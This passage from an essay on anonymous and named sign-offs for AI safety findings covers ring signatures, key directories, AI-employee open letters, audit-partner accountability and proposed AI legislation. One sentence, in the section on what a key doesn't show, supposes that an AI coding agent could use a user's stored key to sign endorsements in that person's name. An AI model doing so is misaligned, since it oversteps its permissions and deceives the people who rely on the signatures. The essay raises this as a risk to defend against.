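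This penalty makes sense in an anonymous election, where nobody should vote for two candidates, but it is too harsh for a safety review. An evaluator who endorses a finding in March and discovers an error in April ought to object, but doing so under the same label would reveal her name. Even correcting a typo could expose her, because the corrected text counts as a different statement. A committee that only wants to count each signer once would be better off with an ordinary linkable scheme, which lets it discard duplicates without identifying anyone.

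### Several signers, one signature

Threshold ring signatures don't use tags, because the signers make a single signature together. Bresson, Stern and Szydlo introduced the idea in *Threshold Ring Signatures and Applications to Ad-hoc Groups* (2002).

Suppose Alice and Ben want to prove that at least two of the twelve evaluators object. They could divide the twelve into two groups, with one of them in each, and each close a ring over their own group. This would prove that two people signed, but it would also reveal that the signers were in different groups. Bresson and colleagues hide this by using several divisions at once:

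1. Number the evaluators from 1 to 12 and write each number with four binary digits. Alice is 5, or 0101, and Ben is 6, or 0110.
2. Each digit gives one way to divide the evaluators, with the zeros in one group and the ones in the other. Any two people have different numbers, so at least one of the four divisions separates them.
3. Alice and Ben choose a division that separates them, such as the one based on the last digit, and each closes the ring for one group.
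4. They use another ring, this time over the four divisions, to prove that they closed both groups in at least one division without showing which.

The number of divisions grows quickly as the threshold rises, so the method suits small numbers of signers. Newer schemes, such as Chiang and colleagues' post-quantum scheme, are more practical.

In Bresson and colleagues' scheme, Alice and Ben have to find each other before they can sign. Alice may have to ask several colleagues whether they also think the safeguards are insufficient, and any of them could tell management. With linkable ring signatures, she can sign alone, and the number of objections can grow as others do the same. Threshold ring signatures therefore work better for people who already trust each other, and linkable ones for a large group such as the 200 readers.

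### How two open letters counted their signers

AI company employees have already had to prove how many of them supported a statement. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse as well.

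Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 signers from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening of its coverage. By the time Engadget published *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, more than 450 people had signed, about half of them anonymously.

A single ring signature would have been useless here. Google's parent company has nearly 200,000 employees. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of signing such a letter, there would again be an 87% chance that at least one would sign. The signers also wanted colleagues at both companies to know how many others shared their position, so they needed a credible count.

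The letter relied on trusted organisers to verify that each signer was eligible. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. According to the letter's website, one organiser could see an anonymous signer's identity for 24 hours before the organisers deleted it. Their public record of mistakes listed one false signature and two duplicates. This is a low error rate for several hundred signatures, although it includes only the mistakes they noticed. It is also slightly unclear who was eligible, because Engadget describes all the signers as current employees, while the letter's FAQ also invited former ones.

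The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. The copy has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 appear only as "Anonymous" with an employer. The largest groups came from Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62). Willison gives the total as 1,324 a few days later.

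Signing was presumably less risky this time. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Still, 24% of the launch-day signatories withheld their names.

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) calls the signatories "verified", but the statement, The Next Web's report and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) don't explain who checked them or how.

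One signer's experience suggests that the organisers knew at least some of the signers' real names. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that an OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name and the organisers decided to display his pseudonym instead. They may have handled the 267 anonymous signatories similarly.

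### What cryptography would change

If the organisers of either letter had a reliable list with one public key for every eligible employee, they could ask each signer for a linkable ring signature with the letter's name as its label. No organiser would then need to see who the anonymous signers were, even for 24 hours. With the February letter, a hacker or a court might have obtained the names during that time, and the signers couldn't check that the organisers deleted them afterwards.

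Each of the two duplicates would have had the same tag as that person's first signature. Nobody without an eligible key could have added a false signature, and anyone could have recounted the total. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) puts the number of OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at 394. If each had used a ring of about 10,500 colleagues and the Monero-style scheme, the signatures would together take up roughly 260 megabytes, which is large but manageable. Newer designs would need far less.

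EthSystems' *Resilient Civic Participation* describes a petition system that goes further and publishes only the totals. Each signer proves eligibility and can sign a given petition only once. A relay combines many signatures into a single proof and records it on the Ethereum blockchain with a count for each class of signer. If the classes were employers, this would give the same kind of figures as the two letters. EthSystems also considers lists of employees who want to organise at work, where a hostile employer might retaliate. In its analysis, pressure to disclose names falls on whoever checks the signers, so the system is designed to leave that party with no list to hand over.

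But tags could expose signers for longer. If the February organisers did delete the names, an employer who later seizes an employee's laptop can't check whether that person signed. With a published tag, the employer could check years later if the laptop still held the key. Signers would no longer have to trust an organiser for a day, but they would have to protect or destroy their keys for as long as being identified could hurt them.

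Attitudes at a company can change in that time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, and they say the handling of the firings made former colleagues afraid to speak. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* is unlikely to have been the reason for the firings, since the company had endorsed it. But an employee who felt safe signing in July might no longer have felt safe after the firings.

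Cryptography also wouldn't supply the list of keys, and an employer has little reason to help with a letter that criticises it. Nor would cryptography settle which group to compare the count with. Mowshowitz quotes a calculation that divides the number of signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn, which gives 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure seems to count all 199 Google signers, including at least one from its cloud business, but divides them by only 10,219 employees. Those 199 people are about 0.1% of everyone at Google's parent company.

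An anonymous count also hides the signers' roles. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted attention partly because chief scientists and a chief executive signed it, and 267 entries marked "Anonymous" can't have the same effect. A ring limited to people with a certain role, such as senior safety researchers, can restore some of that information, but a smaller ring makes the signer easier to guess.

Even a perfect count would not show what the signers meant. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found large differences among signers' published comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wanted to make people aware that coordination might be necessary, and hoped the companies would start without the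 government. A safety endorsement can avoid some of this ambiguity by referring to one numbered claim in a particular version of a report.

Influence between signers also matters more for safety endorsements than for the letters. People who sign a petition because respected colleagues did are still supporters, and the organisers can fairly count them. But if twenty-seven experts endorse a safety finding because three others did, the count of thirty may reflect the judgement of only three people. A developer that wants thirty separate judgements should collect all the endorsements before anyone sees the tally.

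## Where would the keys come from, and who decides who belongs in the ring?

To sign in a ring with Ben and Carla, Alice needs their public keys, and her readers need some reason to believe that the keys belong to Ben and Carla. Most people have never published a key. In *Ring Signatures for Anonymous Sourcing in Journalism*, a draft about leaks to the press, Sarathy and Kerner (2019) concede that their plan assumes a directory of certified keys that mostly doesn't exist. They also warn that a few prominent leaks might discourage officials from publishing a key, since anyone could then list them in a ring.

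AI developers have an advantage here, because they employ many programmers, who often have published keys.

### Keys published for another purpose

Programmers commonly use an SSH key to connect to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. GitHub publishes each user's public SSH keys at a predictable web address. Hall-Andersen's *Git-Ring; Easy SSH Ring Signatures* is a program that turns these keys into rings. Alice types her statement and the name of an organisation on GitHub. The program downloads the members' public keys, finds her private key on her computer and makes the signature. In Hall-Andersen's example, a ring for the WireGuard software project has nine keys belonging to only six people, so a reader who counts keys would overestimate the number of possible signers.

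Git-ring can mix these different types of keys because it uses the 1994 method of Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers, which Hall-Andersen explains in a companion post, *a key in the shape of a question mark*. Each member still has a challenge and a response, but the challenges together have to match a hash of the statement, the keys and everyone's R values, rather than forming a circle.

The earlier small numbers show how this works, with ordinary addition in place of git-ring's ⊕. Alice makes up the challenge 2 and response 6 for Ben, and the challenge 3 and response 1 for Carla. Their R values are then 2 and 9, and Alice's nonce gives 18 as before. Suppose the hash is (5 + 2 + 18 + 9) mod 11 = 1. The three challenges must add up to the hash mod 11, so Alice's must be 7, because 2 + 3 + 7 = 12, which is 1 mod 11. Her private key gives the response 6 − 7·7, which is 1 mod 11. A reader checks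 each member's numbers separately, so Ben could have an RSA key and Carla an elliptic-curve one.

A company's administrators decide who belongs to its GitHub organisation, but people with personal accounts upload their own keys. The company could remove Alice from the organisation, but it couldn't easily add a key under her name. Some organisations hide their members. Git-ring can use Alice's GitHub login to find these hidden members, but an outside reader might not be able to confirm that the ring matches the organisation.

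Nostr, an open protocol for social media, is another source of keys, because its users hold their own key pairs. AbdelStark's *Nostringer Ring Signatures (Rust)* uses them to make plain or linkable ring signatures, and takes about 13 milliseconds to sign in a ring of 100. Abdel (2025) wrote the first version after talking to someone who wanted accredited wallet developers to review wallets anonymously, because the developers compete with each other. This use is unusually close to an anonymous safety endorsement, where experts would also be assessing the work of people they know.

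Nostringer's linkable tag depends only on the signer's key, so it would connect everything Alice signed in this mode. A committee would need to modify the software to get a new tag for each question.

### Would AI company staff use them?

*Today's ring signatures and related tools*, the second of two posts on the forum LessWrong, favours Nostr keys. Its author doesn't expect Anthropic and OpenAI employees to join Nostr and make themselves available for other people's rings, and thinks that if they ever did, it would probably be after many other people had. The author estimates that Nostr has only a few thousand users.

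The author had already tried another approach, a Mac app called ZebraSign. Its keys had no other use, so people would have had to create them mostly out of altruism. According to *ZebraSign*, each key also comes with a certificate signed by the key's own holder. This shows only who the holder claims to be, so anyone could make a key in Ben's name.

To show how little cooperation a ring needs, the author posted a message signed in a ring whose only other member was the whistleblower Edward Snowden. The post also lists Spartacus, an app that doesn't use ring signatures. It hides the names of people who endorse a statement until enough have joined (at least eight), then reveals them all at once. This could suit experts who would sign openly but don't want to be first.

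There seems to be no more detailed public plan for ring signatures at an AI developer.

### Keys that somebody else creates

*Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to give people keys without asking them. Its servers create a key pair for any Facebook account on request, even if the account's owner never collects the private key. Alice could therefore form a ring with colleagues who know nothing about cryptography.

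Several independent servers each create one part of her private key, and her software adds the parts together. Suppose three servers give her 4, 9 and 5. These add up to 18, so her private key is 7 mod 11. The matching public parts are 16, 6 and 9, and their product mod 23 is 13, her public key. Anyone can multiply the public parts without learning the private ones.

All the servers would have to collude to reconstruct her private key. They could then sign as her and recognise her earlier signatures, because Crypto-Book uses linkable ring signatures. Facebook could impersonate her and collect the key, so the system can also require a login from a second company, such as PayPal.

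Alice could also reveal her identity by collecting a key shortly before an objection appears. She therefore uses an anonymity network to ask the servers to invite several people, including herself. If some of the others also collect their keys, the timing reveals less.

An AI developer could connect such a system to its work accounts instead of Facebook. But whoever administers those accounts might then be able to log in as any employee and collect that person's key.

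StealthNote doesn't need a ring at all. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, describes it as an app for posting anonymously as a member of an organisation, using a Google work account. mempirate (2025) explains the mechanism:

1. Alice's browser creates a short-lived key pair and includes the public key in a request to sign in with Google.
2. Google returns a token, a short text that contains her email address and the value from her request. Google signs the token.
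3. Her browser makes a zero-knowledge proof that Google signed a token containing this public key and an email address at her employer's domain. The proof hides the rest of the address.
4. She signs her message with the short-lived private key. A reader checks that signature, the proof, the key's expiry date and Google's own public key.

StealthNote is much easier to use than git-ring at a company whose staff have Google work accounts, because no colleague needs to have published a key. But the possible signers are everyone with an address at the domain, and Alice can't narrow them to the twelve evaluators. Google also sees which account made the sign-in request, so the request mustn't contain the public key in a form that Google could later match to a published message. mempirate describes a related system, zkLogin, that prevents this by hashing the key with a random number. The employer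 may still be able to see that Alice used her work account to sign in to StealthNote.

Guo and Chung (2023), in *Nozee*, had already used sign-in tokens to prove membership of an organisation. None of these tools is ready for a decision that could cost someone a job:

| Tool | Source of the keys | Ring signature? | Security audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Git-ring | SSH keys on GitHub or GitLab | Yes | None; alpha software |
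| Nostringer | Nostr accounts | Yes, plain or linkable | None; its documentation strongly discourages real use |
| Crypto-Book | Servers create them for online accounts | Yes, linkable | None reported; research prototype |
| StealthNote | Short-lived keys tied to Google work accounts | No, a zero-knowledge proof | None reported |

### What a key doesn't show

Even a genuine key reveals little about its owner's job. An AI developer's GitHub organisation could include safety evaluators, web designers and outside contributors. Its member list doesn't show who has read the unredacted Risk Report, or who resigned last month but still has an account.

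An anonymous credential could add this information. *Anonymous credentials* compares it to a driver's licence whose holder can prove a single fact, such as being old enough, without revealing the others. Alice's credential could record her role, her access to the report and an expiry date. She could then prove "I am a safety evaluator and I had access to the full report" without giving her name. Somebody still has to issue the credential and get those facts right. Each fact she proves also leaves fewer people who could have signed.

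A valid signature also doesn't show that a person made it. Git-ring finds the private key on Alice's computer automatically, so an AI coding agent with permission to run commands there might be able to sign an endorsement that looks exactly like one of hers. Protecting the key with a password that the agent doesn't have would help. So would a hardware token that Alice has to touch, although most such tokens can make only ordinary signatures, not ring signatures.

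### Keys that the employer controls

If management runs the directory, it could fake an endorsement by listing an invented employee and signing with that employee's key, as the issuer of a group signature could. If it also created the staff's keys and kept copies, it could sign as a real employee, such as Ben.

A verifier can contact people on the list through an independent route, confirm that they exist, and ask each to sign a fresh random number with the listed key. Checking a random sample usually detects large-scale fraud. If 30 of 200 keys were fake, enough to fabricate 30 endorsements, a random sample of 20 would include at least one fake about 97% of the time. If only one key were fake, a sample of the same size would miss it 90% of the time, and that key would be enough to fabricate an endorsement. A reader who relies on a single signature therefore needs to check every key.

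The random number test shows that Ben has his private key, but someone else could also have a copy. To rule that out, the verifier would have to know how Ben created the key. It would be safer for staff to create keys on their own devices and send only the public half to the directory.

An employer could also use the directory to identify a signer. It could create eight fake keys and include a different selection in each person's copy. Eight keys allow 2⁸ = 256 selections, enough to give each of 200 employees a unique directory. If Alice used her whole copy as the ring, the list of keys in her signature would identify her, even though the signature was perfectly anonymous. She can prevent this by comparing a hash of her copy with her colleagues' hashes, or by using only a copy that an outside body has published. She should compare hashes routinely, since asking colleagues for theirs just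 before an objection would attract attention.

### People who never saw the evaluation

A ring can be padded with real people who have genuine keys but know nothing about the matter. A screenshot from Maheswaran and colleagues shows a user forming a ring with Brad Pitt, Barack Obama and Tiger Woods. At an AI developer, the padding would be harder to notice. A ring of twelve evaluators and 188 other employees might look like an impressive group of 200 insiders. But if all 200 were equally willing to endorse the model, the chance that the signer was an evaluator would be only 6%.

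Sarathy and Kerner advise journalists to use the most specific description that fits every member of a ring. For this ring, that would be "an employee", however many experts it includes. The padding also protects the signer less than it would if all members were equally likely to have signed. Ronge, Egger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Foundations of Ring Sampling* that ring members generally aren't, and that this has led to devastating attacks on anonymity in Monero.

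The Board could compare the ring with the company's record of who opened the full report. If it didn't trust that record, it could ask the signer for evidence that she had the report. Alice's software would hash the full report together with her statement, and the Board could recompute the hash from its own copy. Someone without the report couldn't produce this hash unless someone who had it helped.

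Changing a single character of the report changes the hash. If the company had put tiny differences in each employee's copy, Alice's hash wouldn't match the Board's, but management could test every version until it found hers. The employees would need to confirm beforehand that they all had the same file. Outsiders couldn't use the test because they don't have the full report.

### Keys of people who have left

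Suppose Carla leaves in June and the company publishes a Risk Report in August. If her key is still on the list, she can endorse the report as a "current evaluator" without having seen it. Her name also makes the ring seem to hide the signer better than it does, because if an objection mentions something that happened in July, her former colleagues will assume she didn't write it.

A directory should therefore record when each key became valid for a particular role and when it stopped being valid. The verifier needs a reliable date for the signature and the directory as it was on that date. Sarathy and Kerner suggest dating the signature with a trusted time-stamping service or a blockchain transaction. The verifier could then reject a September signature whose ring includes Carla but accept one from May.

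Crypto-Book handles this partly by replacing everyone's keys every few months. Its servers can no longer recreate the old private keys, but they keep the old public keys so that people can still check old signatures. An employer's directory could do the same and give new keys only to people who still work there.

Sarathy and Kerner warn that anyone who publishes a key just before a leak becomes the obvious suspect. Giving the whole staff new keys on the same day would be much safer.

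Sometimes, though, the ring should include people who have left. A former evaluator may know better than anyone that a test was flawed, and may be freer to object. Defining the ring as "people who worked on this test, including former staff" would describe such a signer accurately.

### Who should run the directory?

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the key directory because it already knows who works there, what they do and which files they opened. It could publish the directory quickly and update it whenever someone left. But it could also leave out a likely critic, add invented people or record who downloaded the keys. The improvised ring that Rivest and colleagues described requires no approval, but a ring drawn from this directory would depend on management whenever readers insisted on the official list. The Board could reasonably trust such a directory for routine endorsements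 after a spot check, but not for objections to management.

A regulator could require the company to provide staff lists and punish false entries. The regulator would still depend on the company's records for roles and access, and might have no authority over an office in another country. Employees would also have to accept a government register of people with access to sensitive safety findings. An American government directory would be a poor choice for a statement like the February open letter, which opposed demands from the US Department of Defense. Signers would have to wait for officials to approve their keys and would be limited to the roles those officials recognised.

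An outside body, such as a university or a professional association, would be more independent of both. AIWI, which studies how concerns about AI get disclosed, has a similar task in its anonymous survey of staff at six AI developers. It says it confirms that respondents work there through "verified entry points", which depend on how it recruits them. An outside body could check work email addresses in a similar way, but confirming who had read an unredacted report would be harder.

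It also couldn't enrol people without their help. If only five of the twelve evaluators registered, Alice could hide among five people at most, and management might regard all five as potential troublemakers. The body could publish the keys without names, so that management couldn't see who had registered. But Alice and her readers would then have to take the body's word that the other four keys belonged to real colleagues.

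The best compromise is probably for every employee to have a key for some ordinary purpose, such as signing code or email. Staff would create their own keys, the developer would list them with roles and dates, and an outside body would check the entries and publish dated copies of the list. Having a key would then reveal nothing about a person's willingness to object, and Alice could choose her ring from the published copy without telling anyone. She would still depend on the developer to list her and describe her role correctly, but the developer would find it much harder to change the list unnoticed after she had signed.

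## What do named and accountable sign-offs achieve?

A named sign-off identifies the person accountable for it, so readers can look into whether the signer is good at the job, owns shares in the developer, or endorsed a model last year that turned out to be dangerous. When the sign-off is anonymous, readers learn only what the key directory records, even if the directory is well run. They might learn, for example, that the endorsement came from one of twelve evaluators with access to the full report.

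### What a name adds

When Alice signs a finding under her own name, anyone can look up what she has published and where she has worked. If she declares that she has no financial interest in the developer, someone who knows otherwise can contradict her. If the finding turns out to be wrong, the Board can ask her what she checked, and a regulator can stop her from signing others.

Some of these benefits don't require a public name. An anonymous credential could prove that Alice has a qualification or owns no shares, but only if its issuer checked. Alice could also build up a record under a permanent pseudonym, and colleagues could use it to send her questions. But nobody can punish Alice without knowing who she is, so sanctions require at least an opener who can identify her.

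A record also takes a long time to become informative. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly passes 1% of risk reports, a careless one wrongly passes 5%, and each reviews three a year. Even if every mistake comes to light, after four years the careful reviewer has an 89% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 54% chance. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely for the careful reviewer. Experts could build a record faster by also signing predictions that they can check within months, such as whether outsiders will get around a model's safeguards in its first 90 days.

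### Naming the audit partner

Financial auditing is the best-studied case. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fairly presented. One of the firm's partners, the engagement partner, leads the work. For a long time, investors in the UK and the US usually saw only the firm's name.

The UK's Companies Act 2006 changed this for financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008. The engagement partner, whom the Act calls the senior statutory auditor, now signs the report in his or her own name on behalf of the firm. Signing doesn't add to the partner's civil liability. The Act lets a company leave the name out of published copies if there is a serious risk of violence or intimidation. That risk was real, since Deloitte had stopped auditing the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences in 2003 after activists targeted Deloitte. The EU's 2006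 audit directive allows a similar exception, but the authorities must still know the name.

The US chose a weaker requirement. Its audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), considered requiring the engagement partner to sign personally, but many in the profession objected, partly because of the legal liability this might create. Since 31 January 2017, firms have instead reported the partner's name on a separate form. Each partner has an identification number, so anyone can search a public database for the other companies the partner audits.

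When a partner is responsible for an audit, regulators can sanction that partner as well as the firm. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the UK's Financial Reporting Council investigated KPMG's audits. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million, fined the partner who had led the audits £350,000, and excluded him from the profession for ten years.

### Did naming improve audits?

Carcello and Li compared UK audits before and after the new rule in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013). Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used indirect measures, including abnormal accruals. Suppose a company reports a profit of £10 million but its business brought in only £6 million in cash. The other £4 million is accruals, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet. If a statistical model predicts accruals of £3 million for a company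 like this, the remaining £1 million is abnormal. It may mean that managers overstated the year's profit and the auditor let them.

After the rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies reported earnings that met a desired threshold. Auditors issued more qualified opinions, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. Audit fees also rose, possibly because auditors did more work or charged for extra risk.

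All of this is what supporters of naming would hope for, but the rule arrived during a financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be stricter. Carcello and Li also used companies in other countries for comparison, which helps, though the crisis didn't affect every country in the same way.

Cunningham, Li, Stein and Wright's *What's in a Name?* (2019) found no convincing evidence that the US rule changed audit quality or fees at first. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, with several comparison groups. For example, if the share of flawed audits falls from 6% to 5% where a rule applies and from 6% to 5.2% where it doesn't, the method credits the rule with only the extra 0.2 percentage points.

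Other research is also mixed. Blay and colleagues (2014) found no improvement after the Netherlands began requiring partners to sign. Doxey and colleagues (2021), in *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?*, found little evidence that US investors reacted to the new forms. But partners do seem to differ, since Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni (2015) found in Swedish data that a partner who was unusually lenient or strict with some clients tended to stay that way over time and with other clients. The partner's name is therefore useful information, even if most investors don't use it.

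The American rule mainly informed the public, which helps explain its result. The audit firm already knew who led each audit, and the PCAOB and other authorities could already investigate that person. Cunningham and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to expect much from publishing a name, but it is little evidence of what would happen if nobody could identify the partner.

DeZoort, Harrison and Taylor (2006) came closer to testing that in an experiment. They asked 160 auditors to make the same kind of judgement, about how large an error has to be before it matters. Some auditors were anonymous, some knew that a superior might review their answer, and others expected to have to justify it or receive feedback. Those under stronger pressure chose stricter limits, differed less from one another and put in more effort. The anonymous group had less reason to be careful because the researchers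 couldn't trace an answer to anyone. A member of a plain ring would be in much the same position, although an expert who cares about safety may be careful anyway.

### Executives who certify the accounts

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress wanted company leaders, as well as auditors, to sign for the accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report risks up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

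This resembles the approval that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer give a Risk Report, because the signers also make the decision. But Anthropic's policy sets no criminal penalty for being wrong.

In June 2002, just before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, in most cases by 14 August. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no meaningful share price reaction for companies that certified on time or for those that didn't, perhaps because investors already knew whom to trust. Hirtle (2006) looked only at bank holding companies and found that their shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% more than expected after certification. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so investors may have learned more from a sworn statement. AI developers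 are also hard to assess, which is a weak reason to expect certification to be worth more there than at an ordinary company.

It is harder to tell whether the Act made accounts more honest, because it introduced many reforms at once. Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies became more cautious afterwards and recognised losses more readily than gains. That might mean companies inflated their profits less, or that executives were protecting themselves.

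The best-known prosecution shows how hard it is to prove what a signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged with false certification under the Act. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. A civil court later ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

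Partly for this reason, many executives ask their subordinates to certify the parts of the accounts that they prepared. An AI developer could do the same with a Risk Report. Before the chief executive approved it, each specialist would sign the numbered claim he or she had checked. This would make it harder for the chief executive to plead ignorance, or for a specialist to say afterwards that checking the claim was somebody else's job.

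### What carries over to AI evaluations?

Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as a sale or a debt. If a company breaks them, it may have to correct its published accounts, and everyone can see that the originals were wrong. AI evaluators have much less guidance. Competent experts can disagree about which tests show that a model won't help someone build a weapon. If an expert puts the chance of a serious accident at 2% and the accident happens, the estimate may still have been reasonable.

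A sanction is fairest when the signer could have known what would break the rules. Alice can safely sign "I ran these tests on this version of the model, with these settings, and the report includes every result." If that is false, she was dishonest or careless. It is much less clear what she should be held responsible for if she signs "this model is safe."

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. Such records matter for the signer too. If Alice wrote down in March what evidence she had and why it convinced her, an investigator can judge her on that record rather than on what everyone learned in September.

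Measuring whether naming improves AI evaluations will also be very difficult. Suppose naming reduced serious errors from 5% of reports to 4%. A simple comparison would need about 6,700 reports with names and 6,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers that each publish two reports a year would take more than a thousand years to produce that many. Anyone deciding whether to name AI evaluators therefore has to rely on reasoning and on evidence from other fields.

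### Must anyone at the developer sign?

A California bill came close to applying the Sarbanes-Oxley approach to AI. The June 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It required developers of non-exempt models to submit a certificate of compliance each year, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

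The certificate had to state that the developer complied with the law, describe the model's hazardous capabilities, and assess the risk that the developer's own safety protocol might not be enough. It did not require the officer to swear that the model was safe. Perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake does not qualify. But California law treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker doesn't know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. A well-advised officer would therefore have hedged anything uncertain, which might have improved the safety assessment.

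Critics warned that the bill could send AI developers to prison. In August 2024 legislators removed the perjury penalty but kept the signed annual statement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead have outsiders sign. Its sponsors proposed it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text sets out two kinds of outside review, depending on the developer's size.

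A developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The audit report lists everyone who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer can't make payment depend on what the auditor finds.

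A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which judges whether its protections are adequate. The organisation reports to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at least every six months. Its lead assessment partner signs to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. Within two weeks of receiving a report, the developer must describe how it will fix any problems. The partner then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether those fixes are enough.

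The certificate with each report covers facts that an investigator could later check, but the judgement about safety is in the report itself. The bill counts protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest partners could easily weigh these differently.

The developer's own officers don't have to sign either kind of report. The company must give the government the name of a person who receives inquiries, but that person doesn't vouch for anything. The auditor also assesses whether the company has made senior staff responsible for its framework and given them enough power to carry it out. If the company breaks these rules, the company itself pays a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day.

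The two outside signers would also differ in how public they were. The developer may redact the verification report to prevent a clearly unwarranted invasion of privacy, so it could try to remove the partner's name. The bill lists no such ground for redacting the annual audit. The government could still find out who signed either document.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That keeps the rules flexible while the science changes. But each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when applying for a licence, so the government would judge a partner partly against a plan the partner's employer wrote.

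Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to its official *Section-by-Section Summary*, the July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency and auditing. That probably would have ruled out a certificate like California's. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still require such a certificate.

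| Arrangement | Who signs? | What does the signer vouch for? | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The company's accounts and their own disclosures to its auditors | Law since 2002 |
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Chief technology officer or somebody more senior | Compliance with the bill | Vetoed in 2024 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, annual audit | Lead auditor | The results of the compliance audit | Not law |
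| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, verification | Lead assessment partner | An accurate report by a qualified, independent organisation | Not law |

Meanwhile, six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have voluntarily agreed with the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The commitments set no deadline for finishing the audits, and the list of deadlines doesn't require anyone to sign the results.

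### How much did the auditor see?

A lead auditor's name means little if readers don't know how much access the auditor had. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.

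At AAL-2, auditors get more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. This level is the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

They also want each audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. This would protect Alice from having her name attached to a model that the developer had since modified. To keep auditors honest, they propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation.

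Their own paper shows why a list of names can be hard to interpret. It has 48 authors, but according to a note, everyone except Brundage may disagree with some of its claims, so the other 47 names show only that those people contributed.

Anthropic requires external reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities and to know how such evaluations can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so a group whose income depends entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies wouldn't qualify. Reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, have a family or romantic relationship with anyone there, or share a home with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

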